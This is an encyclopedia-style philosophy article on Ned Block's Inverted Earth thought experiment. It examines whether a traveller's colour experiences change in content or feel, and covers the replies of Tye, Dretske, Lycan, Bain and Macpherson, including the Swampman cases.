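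Even if both of Block's premises about the traveller are true, he needs a separate argument against short-arm functionalism to show that there are qualia in his sense. The debate therefore returns to the inverted spectrum, where the question is whether two colour experiences could be swapped without changing anything in a person's internal organisation. Inverted Earth doesn't help to answer this, because nothing inside the traveller is swapped.

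### Strong and weak representationalism

Macpherson borrows two labels from Alex Byrne and David Hilbert. An experience is blue-*representing* if it represents the colour blue, and blue-*feeling* if it has the phenomenal character that people's experiences normally have when they see blue things. If Block is right, the traveller's experiences of the sky and of bananas (which are blue on Inverted Earth) compare as follows.

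| Object | Planet | Content | Feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Earth | Blue | Blue-feeling |
| Banana | Earth | Yellow | Yellow-feeling |
| Sky | Inverted Earth, after 50 years | Yellow | Blue-feeling |
| Banana | Inverted Earth, after 50 years | Blue | Yellow-feeling |

The comparison between the two skies counts against strong representationalism. The traveller's experiences of them feel the same but have different contents, which is impossible if an experience's character and its content are the same thing.

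Weak representationalism forbids only a change of feel without a change of content, so it allows experiences with different contents to feel alike. Block argues that the feel of the traveller's experience doesn't change, which is consistent with this view. Bartlett notes that Tye and Brian McLaughlin both concluded in 2003 that Inverted Earth doesn't threaten the weak form. McLaughlin rejects even the weak form, but he uses the inverted spectrum to argue against it.

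Macpherson answers by comparing experiences of different objects. The traveller's experience of the sky on Inverted Earth represents yellow, as did her experience of a banana on Earth, but the first feels blue and the second felt yellow. The two experiences have the same colour content but different feels, which weak representationalism rules out. Bartlett concludes that Tye and McLaughlin are strictly right if they mean only to compare an object on Earth with its counterpart on Inverted Earth, but that this hardly matters, because Block can choose other objects.

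A weak representationalist might object that an experience of the sky and an experience of a banana differ in content even if they represent the same colour, since only one represents something long and curved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that avoids this objection. The counterparts of Earth's red peppers are green, so the traveller can find one on Inverted Earth that matches a green pepper she used to see at home in shape and exact shade. White is the same on both planets, so each pepper can be on a white plate. By age 65, her experience of the pepper on Inverted Earth represents a green pepper on a white plate, as her experience on Earth did, but it feels like seeing a red one.

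Macpherson's comparison needs more from premise 1 than the comparison between the skies does. To refute strong representationalism, Block only has to show that the content of the traveller's experience of the sky changes. Even if it came to represent something indefinite, such as "blue or yellow", the argument would work, because the content would have changed while the feel stayed the same. Weak representationalism would survive that change, because none of her experiences on Earth had the content "blue or yellow", so none had the same content with a different feel. Block can refute the weak form only if her experience ends up representing yellow, as her experience of bananas on Earth did. If the typical-cause theory is right, 50 years under a yellow sky should be enough for that.

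### Three claims that cannot all be true

Inverted Earth is one way into a more general problem. Many philosophers have found each of these claims attractive:

- Content is wide: internal duplicates can have experiences with different contents.
- Character is fixed by content.
- Character is narrow: internal duplicates always have experiences with the same feel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a contradiction from the premises, using the strong form of the second claim. Suppose the traveller has a duplicate who stayed on Earth. At 65, each looks up at her own sky, and everything from their retinas inward is the same. If content is wide in the way the typical-cause theory implies, the traveller's experience represents yellow and her duplicate's represents blue. The two experiences must then feel different if character is content, but they must feel the same if character is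 narrow.

With weak representationalism, deriving the contradiction takes an extra step, because the view allows experiences with different contents to feel alike. Macpherson uses the example of a banana, which the traveller's duplicate on Earth sees as yellow. The traveller's experience of the sky also represents yellow, so according to weak representationalism it must feel like her duplicate's experience of a banana. But if character is narrow, it must feel like her duplicate's experience of a blue sky. It can't feel like both, because those two experiences feel different to the duplicate.

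So at least one of the three claims is false, even if no one ever visits Inverted Earth. The thought experiment is useful because it may help people decide which claim to reject. Most participants in the debate assume that a perceiver's surroundings could change this drastically while everything inside her stayed the same, though Susan Hurley and Erik Myin have questioned this. Philosophers who accept the assumption have given the following answers.

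| Philosopher | Claim rejected | What the sky experience represents at 65 | How it feels at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Character is fixed by content | Yellow | As it did on Earth |
| Harman, and Tye in a reply he later dropped | Character is narrow | Yellow | Different |
| Dretske, and Tye in his later view | Character is narrow | Blue | As it did on Earth |
| Chalmers | Content is wide, for the kind of content that fixes character | The same as on Earth, in that kind of content | As it did on Earth |

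Dretske denies premise 1 of Block's argument, so he can agree with Block that the sky feels the same to the traveller as it always did, while still holding that character is wide. He thinks character depends on evolutionary history, and that moving to another planet is not the kind of external change that affects it. Tye's later view has the same structure, with optimal conditions in place of evolution. On both views, the traveller's experience has the same content and feel as it had on Earth.

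The traveller's case also can't establish by itself that character is narrow, because that is a claim about all possible duplicates, and her case is at most one example of a feel that stays the same when the surroundings change. But one clear example of a feel that differs only because the surroundings do would show that character is wide. Harman and Lycan have both defended the possibility that the traveller is such an example. If she is, the sky has come to look yellow to her even though nothing inside her differs from how it would have been had she stayed at home.

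## Could the traveller's experience change without her noticing?

If the traveller's experience changes, the sky looks blue to her at 15 and yellow at 65. Blue and yellow look about as different as two colours can, yet she never notices a change. Block takes this as good evidence that her experience did not change. Lycan and Tye have both tried to explain how it could have changed without her noticing.

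### What her failure to notice is worth

In *Mental Paint and Mental Latex* (1996), Block compares two of the traveller's birthdays. On her last birthday before leaving Earth, she looks at a clear blue sky. On a birthday years later, on Inverted Earth, she looks at a yellow sky and can't tell the difference. She sincerely says the sky looks the way it always has, and Block asks why we shouldn't believe her. Robert Stalnaker (1996), whom Bartlett cites, adds that even if someone told her about the journey, she couldn't say when it had happened.

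The same reasoning would not work for thoughts. Someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth doesn't notice when she starts thinking about XYZ instead of H2O, and externalists don't conclude that she is still thinking about H2O. Block therefore needs a reason to treat the feel of experience differently. In a passage from *Is Experiencing Just Representing?* (1998) that Bain quotes, he says that people can necessarily notice a change in phenomenal character if it is big enough and fast enough. He thinks content is different because events entirely outside a person can change it. According to Macpherson's *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character* (2000), Sydney Shoemaker similarly thinks that being sensitive to changes in phenomenal character, whatever causes them, is part of what it is to have experiences with such a character.

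Experiments on "change blindness" are a possible objection to Block's principle. People often fail to see that a picture has changed if the change coincides with a blink or a flicker, or if an object changes colour very slowly. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers counted the passes that one group of basketball players made, and about half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Macpherson replies that people miss changes only under special conditions, which needn't apply to the traveller, who can stare at the sky with her full attention. Slow changes are harder to dismiss, but the traveller's experience of every coloured thing would have to change, and Macpherson knew of no experiment that had slowly altered all the colours in a scene.

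Lycan objected that Block assumes that character is narrow, which Block's opponents deny. Block does rely on that assumption in the version with adopted twins, but not in the traveller's case, and Bartlett points out that Lycan admits this.

Lycan's complaint still has some merit. What the traveller says about the sky depends on what happens inside her body, and the same things would have happened there if she had stayed at home. She would therefore report no change whether or not the sky had come to look different. If Block's principle is right and people can always notice a large, fast change in how things feel, then a change of surroundings alone can never produce one. Anyone who thinks that character is wide will have to reject the principle or make an exception to it. But the principle comes from the ordinary idea that people can tell how things feel to them, not from a theory about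 the brain, and most of us accept that idea before we have heard of supervenience. Her failure to notice a change is some evidence that her experience has stayed the same, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain how she could be wrong.

### How she might miss the change

Block's principle covers only fast changes. In *Consciousness and Experience* (1996), Lycan suggests that the traveller's experience changes slowly. If its content shifts over decades, its feel might shift at the same rate, and the difference in how the sky looks from one day to the next would be too small for her to notice. Tye agrees that the change would have to be gradual.

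This could explain why she notices nothing from day to day, but not why she notices nothing over 50 years. A man whose hair turns grey over 20 years never sees it happen, but he remembers that it used to be brown. The traveller should likewise remember that the sky used to look different, unless her memory is faulty. Tye (1998), in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*, argues that it is, and Lycan defends much the same idea.

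At 65, the traveller says, "The sky was blue when I was a girl." By "blue" she now means yellow, so she is saying that the sky on Earth was yellow, which is false. Her belief was true when she formed it, and it became false without her changing her mind. Tye thinks the same happens to her visual memories. When she pictures the sky of her childhood, her image now represents a yellow sky. According to representationalism, it must then feel like an image of a yellow sky too, so her inaccurate memory matches her accurate perception when she looks up.

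Macpherson finds this hard to reconcile with the transparency of experience. If people are aware only of what their experiences represent, we might expect the traveller to remember what hers represented, which was blue. Tye can reply that the brain stores symbols, not the content itself. In his account, a visual memory is a kind of grid filled with symbols for colours and other features. The symbols on the traveller's grid stay the same but come to stand for different colours, just as her word "blue" does. She is never aware of the symbols, only of what they currently represent.

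Block asked how the feel of the traveller's perceptions could change without her noticing. His opponents answered that the feel of her memories changes without her noticing. Block called this defence "a bit pathetic" and wanted an independent reason to believe it. Lycan protested that he had assumed only that the *content* of memories is wide, which Block accepts. Bartlett replied that this doesn't help unless the feel of memories is wide as well, because the remembered look of the sky has to match its present look. Someone could accept that the traveller now has a false belief about the sky on Earth and still hold that the sky looks blue when she pictures it.

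Bernard Molyneux suggested to Bartlett a way to close this gap. Stored memories aren't conscious, so the brain can't store an experience as an experience and must store a description instead. If the content of descriptions is wide, the look of a remembered sky will be wide too. Bartlett doubts that experiences and descriptions are the only two options.

In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), Tye draws on psychology to argue that remembering a scene is more like making a sketch than taking out an old photograph, and that people make the sketch with the concepts they have now. Lalor (1999), in *Intentionality and Qualia*, develops this idea in response to Block's demand for an independent reason. He compares colour memories to juice concentrate. On his account, the brain saves space by leaving out colour, then puts it back later using the current settings of the visual system.

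Lalor describes a good deal of evidence that colour memory is unreliable. Elizabeth Loftus (1977) got people who had seen a green car in a staged accident to remember it as blue. John Yuille and Judith Cutshall (1986) found that witnesses to a real murder made mistakes about colours even when they remembered most other things very accurately. People who reported vivid visual memories did worse than others on tests of colour memory. Lalor concludes that Block is wrong to trust the traveller's memory of how things looked on Earth.

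These experiments make it easier to believe that she might misremember colours, but they don't support the particular mistake that Tye needs. When misinformation leads a witness to remember a green car as blue, something happens inside her head to distort her memory. Nothing like that has to happen to the traveller. Suppose she has a duplicate who stayed on Earth, and both picture the sky they saw at 15, with their brains going through the same process. If the duplicate's mental image is accurate, the traveller's can be inaccurate only because the same image now represents something else. This is the claim about wide memory that Block wanted a reason to believe. Lalor thinks that feedback from the new planet retunes the traveller's visual system, but the lenses cancel the change in colours before it reaches her retinas, so her visual system receives nothing that could retune it.

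### Why think that the sky looks different at all?

Bartlett objects that even if these explanations all work, they show only that the traveller might not notice if the sky came to look yellow, not that it does come to look yellow.

Bartlett thinks that Lycan and Tye have misunderstood who has to prove what. They treat Inverted Earth as Block's counterexample, which they only have to rebut. But Harman first used Inverted Earth to illustrate the opposite conclusion, and Bartlett argues that it ought to support wide character as Twin Earth supported wide content. Putnam described a case that makes it plausible that the two Oscars mean different things by "water", rather than just complaining that nobody had shown they mean the same thing. Inverted Earth doesn't make wide character plausible to most people. Even Burge, whose work did much to popularise content externalism, says he has long found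 representationalism hard to believe. If the only reason to think that the sky looks yellow to the traveller is that the typical-cause theory implies it, her case can't be a reason to accept the theory.

Bartlett also objects that the explanations appealing to slow change and reconstructed memories depend on ordinary human limitations, which a different traveller might not have. He imagines that surgeons upgrade the visual system of a traveller, Kay, before her journey so that she can detect even a very slow change of colour. If tomatoes gradually come to look different to Kay, she will notice and eventually say so. Her remark must have a physical cause in her body. So the move must have changed something inside her, and someone who thinks that character is narrow can say that this internal change made tomatoes look different. The same explanation will cover ordinary travellers if they undergo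 the same change without detecting it. Surgeons could also give a traveller a photographic memory, and then Tye could no longer appeal to the way people reconstruct the past.

A defender of the typical-cause theory should reply that no upgrade would help Kay. On that theory, the change is entirely in her relations to her new surroundings, so it affects nothing inside her, including her improved visual system. Bartlett won't accept this as an argument, because it assumes what the case is meant to make plausible. The reply is consistent, but it makes the appeal to slowness pointless, because if nothing inside Kay changes, she would miss the change even if it happened overnight.

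Bain defends the appeal to memory differently. He thinks Block is the one presenting an argument, and is in effect asking representationalists how the traveller could be so mistaken about her own experience if their view were true. They can answer by explaining what their view implies about her memory. This doesn't beg the question, because Block asked what would follow if the view were true.

Bain also points out that Block himself has to say that the traveller makes a mistake. When she says at 65 that tomatoes look the same colour as they did on Earth, one thing she means is that her experiences represent them as having the same colour. In Block's view that is false, because the content has changed from red to green. If character is content, her mistake about content is also a mistake about character. Block therefore needs a reason to think that she can be wrong about content but not about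 character, and he can't assume that the two are different. His reason is that people rely on character, not content, when they notice differences. Bain thinks that they rely on colour content too. People can tell ripe tomatoes from grass because they see them as having different colours.

Block adds that even if the traveller became a content externalist, she would have no reason to take back her claim that tomatoes look the same to her. Bain replies that she would have a reason if she also became a representationalist. He seems right that a committed representationalist can explain everything she says, so her failure to notice a change does not refute representationalism. But this won't help anyone who is still undecided. The traveller says that nothing has changed, and Bain's defence gives them a way to discount her word but no reason to think that her experience is different.

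### What would she see midway?

Anyone who gives the changed-experience answer also has to explain what things look like to the traveller during the change. Suppose she sees one ripe tomato a day from birth, and each puts her into brain state R. The tomatoes are all red until she moves at age 15. After that they are all green, but they still cause R because of the lenses. The table shows the percentage of R-causing tomatoes that were green, both over her whole life so far and over the previous five years.

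| Age | Green tomatoes, whole life | Green tomatoes, previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 0% |
| 17½ | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 100% |
| 65 | 77% | 100% |

By the age of 30, she has seen about 5,500 red tomatoes and 5,500 green ones. If her whole life determines what R represents, there is now as much reason to say it represents green as red. If only the last five years matter, she reaches this midpoint at 17½. Either way, her internal state is the same as if she had never left Earth. What colour does a tomato look to her at the midpoint?

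Tye defends the changed-experience answer for nearly 12 pages of his 2000 book, then gives it up because he can't explain what the sky would look like while its apparent colour changed from blue to yellow. He considers whether the traveller's experience might represent the sky as blue *or* yellow, but rejects this because blue and yellow are opposites on the hue circle. Bain doesn't see why that should matter. Macpherson objects instead that no plausible phenomenal character goes with such a strange content. Bain replies that strong representationalists identify character with content, so they can say that a strange content is a strange character. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain what the experience would be like.

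On the typical-cause theory, R represents yellow only if yellow things usually cause it. In the illustration they never do, so on this theory the tomato's apparent colour could not pass through orange and yellow as it changes from red to green.

Bill Brewer (2001) suggested that colours would "seep out" of the traveller's experience, so that for a time she would see things in black, white and grey. He connects this with the time when she is worst at telling red from green. But Block's traveller is never bad at telling red from green. At 30 she can pick out a ripe tomato among the leaves as easily as she could at 15, which would be odd if both looked grey to her. Bain objects that even if this account of the midpoint is plausible, it doesn't capture how smooth the change is.

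Bain prefers to treat the midpoint as a case of vagueness. A man who is losing his hair goes through a stage when he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and he doesn't have to be definitely in some third condition. Similarly, Bain suggests, at the midpoint it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a tomato looks red to the traveller, and the same is true of green. It is vague whether her experience represents an ordinary shade of red, which is different from its representing a borderline shade, such as one between red and orange. Perhaps this is because the word "typical" in the typical-cause theory is vague. Bain adds that similar problems arise elsewhere. Content externalists have to explain how thoughts about water gradually become thoughts about XYZ, and almost everyone has to explain how creatures who start life without any thoughts gradually come to have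 them.

Bain's suggestion is a good account of how the *content* of an experience might change, but it is harder to accept as an account of its feel. When a man is going bald, there is a definite fact about how much hair he has, and the only uncertainty is whether to call him "bald". When the traveller looks at a tomato at the age of 30, most people will think there is a definite fact about what it is like for her, even if no colour word describes it. Harman accepted that there might be no such fact about a brain that random events produced in outer space. Bain's suggestion implies that, possibly for years, there might be no such fact about what seeing a tomato is like for an ordinary woman. According to Bartlett, Lycan isn't troubled by the transition at all.

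The transition might also never end. Jane Heal (1998) argued that someone in the traveller's position still remembers Earth, so the blue things she remembers may still help determine what she means by "blue". Her beliefs would then never be only about yellow. Macpherson, who arrived at the same idea independently, applies it to experience. If the content of the traveller's visual experience is also partly blue and partly yellow, a representationalist has to say that the way it feels is partly blue and partly yellow too, and Macpherson finds it hard to see what that could mean.

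### The frequent flyer

A defender of the changed-experience answer could avoid these difficulties by saying that the change is sudden. Perhaps R keeps representing red until enough green things have caused it, and then switches to representing green. Macpherson thinks this only brings back the original problem, because the traveller should notice a sudden change. Defenders therefore can't explain what she sees midway if the change is gradual, or why she misses it if it is sudden.

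Macpherson illustrates the problem with a frequent flyer between the two planets, called Morag in an early version of the example from 2000. Morag wears inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth. She puts them in and takes them out on a spaceship whose grey interior looks the same with or without them. The sky seems to her to look the same on both planets. But suppose the content of her experience depends on which planet she is on, so that the sky looks blue to her on Earth and yellow on Inverted Earth. Her memories must then change too, or she would notice the difference when she arrived.

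Now suppose the flight is very short and Morag spends all of it picturing the sky she has just left. Her mental image has the feel of blue when she takes off from Earth and the feel of yellow by the time she lands. She attends to the image the whole time but notices no change.

Tye allowed that people can miss large changes in how things feel to them, but only when they have to compare the present with the past. He said people have special access to their present experiences but not their past ones, and that no unnoticeable change can occur within a single setting. This doesn't help with Morag, because although she may be wrong about how the sky looked yesterday, the image that changes is one she is having now. If she can miss a change like that, Macpherson argues, it is hard to see how anyone can recognise their experiences or tell them apart.

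A typical-cause theorist could deny that Morag's experience switches every time she travels. If content depends on what has caused a state over several years, then after years of commuting, the causes will be a steady mixture of blue skies and yellow ones. Her experience won't change suddenly, but its content will stay midway between the two for as long as she keeps commuting. Macpherson considers a similar reply, on which Morag's experiences represent neither blue nor yellow because they don't consistently track either, and asks what such experiences could be like.

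Bain thinks people could miss even a sudden change. Suppose the traveller looks at a tomato, blinks while picturing it, and then looks at another tomato as the content of her experience switches from red to green. The second tomato looks green to her. But her memory of the first one has also switched, so she remembers it as looking green and judges that the two look the same. Macpherson would ask why she doesn't notice that her memory has changed.

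Bain answers by distinguishing between not judging that something has changed and judging that it has *not* changed. If the traveller has no opinion about whether her memory has changed, she hasn't made a mistake, so there may be nothing to explain. Nobody can keep checking their memories, and their memories of those memories, forever. If she does judge that her memory is the same, she must be relying on a further memory of what it was like, which will also have switched. The same explanation applies to each further memory until she stops making comparisons.

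Bain's reply may be enough to escape the dilemma, but it leaves the traveller unable to discover the change, even by going home. If she returned to Earth at 65 and took out her lenses, the blue sky would put her into the brain state that yellow skies had been causing for 50 years. On the typical-cause theory, that state would still represent yellow, at least at first, so the sky would look yellow to her. She would say that it looked just as it had on Inverted Earth and when she was a girl. The changed-experience answer could still be true, but support for it has to come from a general theory of experience, because nothing the traveller could observe would count in its favour.

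### Is there a separate case for wide character?

In *The Case for Phenomenal Externalism*, Lycan (2001) combines representationalism with content externalism to argue that phenomenal character is wide, meaning that it depends partly on the subject's environment. Byrne and Tye (2006) make the same argument in *Qualia Ain't in the Head*.

This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about the traveller, so it is independent of Inverted Earth, as Bartlett wants. But it is only as strong as the case for representationalism, which rests partly on transparency and the hope of a physical explanation of consciousness. Block can also reverse the argument and conclude that character isn't content, because content is wide and character is narrow.

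To decide between these arguments, we need to know whether representationalism is more plausible than narrow character. The course handout *internalism externalism conflict* (2009) describes narrow character as a claim that can seem obviously true but is hard to defend against a sceptic. Bartlett suggests that it should at least be the default. Both sides agree that the feel of experience depends on the body, since changing someone's body can change what her experiences are like. Externalists think it also depends on something else, so they should have to give a reason. This gives narrow character only an initial advantage, because Lycan tries to give one.

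For more direct evidence, Lalor describes patients who had lost the feeling in their fingertips and received transplanted nerve tissue. When someone pricked a fingertip with a pin soon after the operation, the patients felt it at the first knuckle, but over time the feeling seemed to move to where the pin was. He also notes that part of the retina turns yellow as people get older, which alters the information that reaches the brain, yet they notice no change in how colours look. Lalor takes such cases to show that how an experience feels depends on what it carries information about. He concludes that tomatoes would come to look green to the traveller, because her experiences of them would come to carry information about green.

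In each of these cases, however, the nervous system is responding to a change in the body, as it is in Harman's lens wearer. The traveller's nervous system has nothing to adjust to, so evidence about adaptation doesn't show that a change of surroundings alone could alter her experience.

Even if Lycan's argument is sound, it doesn't provide what Bartlett asked for either. It would show that *some* internal duplicates differ in what their experiences are like, but not that the traveller and her duplicate on Earth do. To conclude that the sky looks yellow to her, a representationalist also needs a theory on which living on Inverted Earth for 50 years changes what her visual experiences represent. Of the three main theories of content, only the typical-cause theory implies this.

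## Could what her experience represents stay fixed?

A representationalist can deny that the sky comes to look yellow to the traveller. If her experience of it still represents blue at 65, neither its content nor its feel has changed, so Block has no example of one changing without the other. This answer agrees with what the traveller would say, and it doesn't require showing that her memory is unreliable or explaining what a tomato looks like midway. It does require a theory of content on which 50 years of yellow skies make no difference to what her vision represents, and Dretske and Tye each offered one.

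### What her eyes evolved to indicate

Dretske (1995), in *Naturalizing the Mind*, treats the senses much like measuring instruments. A fuel gauge represents how full the tank is because its designers gave it the job of indicating that. If it sticks at "full", it still represents the tank, but wrongly. Natural selection gave the senses their jobs. As Bartlett summarises the view, an experience represents what it indicates when the sensory system works as selection designed it to. What the subject's experience represents therefore depends on her ancestors' surroundings, not her own.

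Dretske holds that beliefs are different, because concepts get their functions from what a person learns during her life. In his theory, the traveller's experience is like the pointer on a kitchen scale, and her belief is like a label stuck beside it. The manufacturer built the scale so that the pointer's position indicates weight. A baker who uses it only for flour sticks a label saying "one loaf" beside the 500-gram mark. If he changes his recipe, he can move the label, but the pointer at that mark still indicates 500 grams.

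Bain's schema gives the following result for her experience of the sky at 65:

- **State S** is the brain state that the sky produces in her. Blue things produced it on Earth, and yellow things produce it now because of the lenses.
- **Circumstances C** are those for which human vision evolved, which means Earth, with nothing artificial in front of the eye.
- **Property F** is whatever colour would produce S in those circumstances. Blue would. Yellow would produce the state she used to be in when she looked at a banana.
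- **So** her experience represents blue.

Nothing in this calculation depends on where she lives now or how long she has been there. Bain compares what the three theories imply about her at three moments. For the sky, the results are:

| Moment | Actual colour of the sky | Typical-cause | Teleological | Optimal-conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day on Earth | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| First morning on Inverted Earth | Yellow | Blue | Blue | Blue |
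| 50 years later | Yellow | Yellow | Blue | Blue |

On Dretske's view, then, the traveller misperceives the colour of almost everything from her arrival on Inverted Earth until she dies, although her beliefs about colour become true again. When she says at 65 that the sky is "blue", she is expressing the true belief that it is yellow, which she bases on an experience that represents the sky as blue. Similarly, a man whose watch is exactly an hour slow could form true beliefs about the time by always reading it as an hour later than it shows. But he would have had to learn this correction, whereas the traveller never learned one.

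Dretske can call the traveller's experience an illusion even though it has served her well for 50 years, because it got its function by being useful to her ancestors, not to her. But he must then deny that a visual state can get a new function through learning, by guiding someone successfully during her own life. If it could, the traveller's success in picking fruit and matching paint might be enough to give her experiences new contents, which is the shift Block needs.

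Lycan's position is harder to classify. Bain groups him with Dretske, while Bartlett finds that *Consciousness and Experience* doesn't commit him to any particular theory of content. Both descriptions make sense if we separate what Lycan believes from what he defends for the sake of argument. His official answer, which he supports by appeal to teleology, is that the content of the traveller's experience does not shift in the story as Block tells it. He defends the changed-experience answer only conditionally, arguing that if the content did shift, the feel would shift with it.

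### Swampman

A theory that ties experience to ancestry has consequences for creatures without ancestors. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house, and nobody can tell the difference.

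Davidson denied that Swampman could think. *Retraction Watch*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces a passage in which he argues that the replica can't mean what he does by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in a context that would give it that meaning. He adds that he doesn't see how the replica could mean anything at all. His argument was about language and thought, and it relied on how words are learned. Dretske's theory extends the result to experience. No process of selection shaped Swampman's eyes and brain, so they have no functions, and his visual states therefore represent nothing. If phenomenal character is a kind of content, there is nothing it is like to be him, and he would feel no pain when he stubbed his toe, even though he would shout and hop about.

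Dretske accepts this. He compares Swampman with a replica of his own Toyota that lightning assembles in a junkyard. If the part that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move when someone fills the tank, Dretske argues that we can't call it broken, because nobody gave it the job of measuring fuel. He thinks we should distrust the intuition that an exact replica of a person must have experiences, just as we should distrust the intuition that an exact replica of a gauge must be a gauge.

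The comparison works well for representation, since nothing can represent wrongly unless it is supposed to do something. It is much less convincing for pain. We can easily accept that the needle in the junkyard car measures nothing, but most people find it very hard to believe that someone clutching his foot is not in pain. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of the mind. Swampman was their most important reason for not adopting the teleological theory, even though the survey was about mental content in general and not only consciousness.

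Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau have replied that a theory of representation is about real organisms, so it doesn't have to give the expected verdict on an imaginary one. Likewise, the chemists who discovered that water is H2O didn't have to account for a liquid on another planet that only looked like water. This reply has some force. *What really lives in the swamp*, a paper on thought experiments in the philosophy of science, says it is far from clear what we should learn from such creatures, though they still appear often in respectable journals. But a representationalist who uses Twin Earth to support content externalism also relies on an outlandish example, and so can't dismiss this one for being outlandish.

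The problem also arises for organisms that could easily exist. Suppose a monkey is born with a mutation that gives her a new kind of colour receptor, which lets her distinguish ripe from unripe fruit when they look the same to the rest of her troop. Selection has not yet favoured the brain states that the receptor produces, so on a strictly evolutionary theory they don't represent anything. According to strong representationalism, they therefore contribute nothing to how the fruit looks to her. Her distant descendants will see the new colours, but only because the mutation helped earlier animals that couldn't see them. It is then hard to see how experience could have contributed to the success that led selection to preserve the mutation. A defender could say that the monkey's new states get their functions from the visual system as a whole, but it isn't obvious how an old function could make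 a state represent a colour that none of her ancestors could distinguish.

Block made a related point in *Is Experiencing Just Representing?*, his 1998 review of Tye's first book on consciousness. The review opens with Swampman marrying Swampwoman and having children with her. Block allows that reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states have any content, but he expects them to accept that the couple's child, Swampchild, has conscious experiences when he talks aloud or silently to himself. Swampchild was born in the usual way and learned to talk from his parents. He lacks a long line of ancestors whose success explains why his eyes work as they do, but it is hard to believe that this could leave him without any experience.

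### Swampman goes to Inverted Earth

Tye did not want to follow Dretske here. According to a course handout by Speaks, Tye's 1995 book suggests a mixed theory. On this theory, evolution determines what experiences represent in creatures that evolved, but something else does so in creatures like Swampman, perhaps whatever normally causes their states in their present surroundings. In his 1998 paper, Tye imagines a swamp duplicate of himself and concedes that it would be implausible to claim it would never have experiences, even if it had none at first.

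This gives Swampman an inner life, but it also brings back the difficulty that the evolutionary theory was meant to remove. Block points out that Swampman could travel to Inverted Earth. If his present surroundings determine what his experiences represent, their content will shift after he has lived there long enough. Like the original traveller, he will notice no change. Tye must then either say that the sky has come to look different to Swampman, as Tye first said about the traveller, or admit that an experience can keep its feel while its content changes. Block needs only one such case to refute the claim that character is content, and the traveller in it doesn't need an evolutionary history.

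The mixed theory is especially awkward if the traveller and a swamp duplicate of her make the journey together. They leave Earth on the same day, wearing identical lenses, and spend the next 50 years side by side. At the end, they are identical from the retinas inward. On the mixed theory, the woman's experience of the sky still represents blue, because its content is the evolved kind, while her duplicate's has come to represent yellow. If an experience's character is its content, the sky looks blue to the woman and yellow to her duplicate. Both say it looks as it always did. Tye would have to say that the woman is right and her duplicate is wrong, although he has the same reasons to trust both.

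### Tye's optimal conditions

In *Consciousness, Color, and Content*, Tye looked for a single theory that would cover both of them. Macpherson reports his definition, which in slightly plainer words reads:

> A state S of a creature represents that P if and only if, under optimal conditions, the creature would be in S when and only when P, and because P.

Conditions are optimal, roughly, when nothing interferes with the perceptual system. The lenses still interfere with the traveller's vision after 50 years, so to find out what her experience represents, we have to ask what would cause it if she took them out. Blue things would, so the content never shifts.

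The definition helps with Swampman because it does not mention the past. He has experiences as soon as he opens his eyes, because it is already true that a blue object in plain view would put him into a certain state. If he later puts on inverting lenses and moves to Inverted Earth, the lenses interfere with his vision too. The traveller and her swamp duplicate both still experience the sky as blue. The theory also seems to handle Macpherson's frequent flyer, who wears lenses only on Inverted Earth. As long as the lenses count as interference, her experience has the same content on both planets, and no mental image has to change during the flight.

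The answer then depends on what counts as interference, and optics alone can't settle that. Abe, who had just put on inverting lenses, and Len, whose species has always had an extra layer in the cornea, both looked at a red cube. Bain stipulates that Len's extra layer, a millimetre thick, is identical to Abe's lenses atom for atom. Yet Tye wants to say that the lenses interfere with Abe's vision while the layer doesn't interfere with Len's.

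Bain explains why someone who believes that colours are real, mind-independent properties of objects should want this too. Suppose Len saw the red cube as green, while Norm, the ordinary human, saw it as red. The cube has only one colour, so at most one of them would be right. But the two are related to the world in symmetrical ways. Each can sort the same objects, uses the same words, and belongs to a species that evolved among the same colours in the same light. Nothing could make Norm's vision accurate and Len's inaccurate. Bain concludes that they see the cube as having the same colour, so the question of who is right does not arise.

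The difference between Abe and Len must therefore be how the layer got there. Interference can be read in at least two ways. It might mean that something outside the creature has tampered with its eyes, or that its eyes depart from the design that evolved in its species. The table applies both readings to five creatures looking at a red cube, which produces in all of them the brain state that green things produce in Norm.

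| Creature | Origin of the inverting layer | Colour represented, if interference is tampering | Colour represented, if interference is departure from evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | He put on lenses a moment ago | Green | Green |
| A human with lenses since birth | Surgeons | Green | Green |
| A human with a new mutation | His own genes | Red | Green |
| Len | The genes of his whole species | Red | Red |
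| A swamp duplicate that forms with lenses in its eyes | Lightning | Red | No answer, because it has no evolved design |

Both readings of "interference" have problems. If interference is tampering, then how the cube looks to someone with an inverting layer from birth depends on whether surgeons or his genes supplied it, even if his eyes, brain and later life are the same in both cases. This reading also implies that a child born with cataracts sees under optimal conditions, because nobody has done anything to her eyes. Most people would say that cataracts interfere with her vision, and the natural explanation is that eyes aren't supposed to be cloudy. But that explanation relies on evolved design, so it can't be applied to a creature from the swamp, which didn't evolve.

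The last row of the table comes from a question Speaks asks. Suppose the traveller's swamp duplicate doesn't travel with her, but materialises on Inverted Earth with inverting lenses already in place. Its eyes have been in this condition for as long as they have existed, so nothing has interfered with them. It isn't clear that the lenses are separate from the eyes. We can distinguish the traveller's eyes from her lenses because we know which she was born with. If the duplicate's lenses count as part of its eyes, its experience of the sky represents yellow, while the traveller's represents blue. Tye would then face the same odd pair of duplicates that he devised the theory to avoid.

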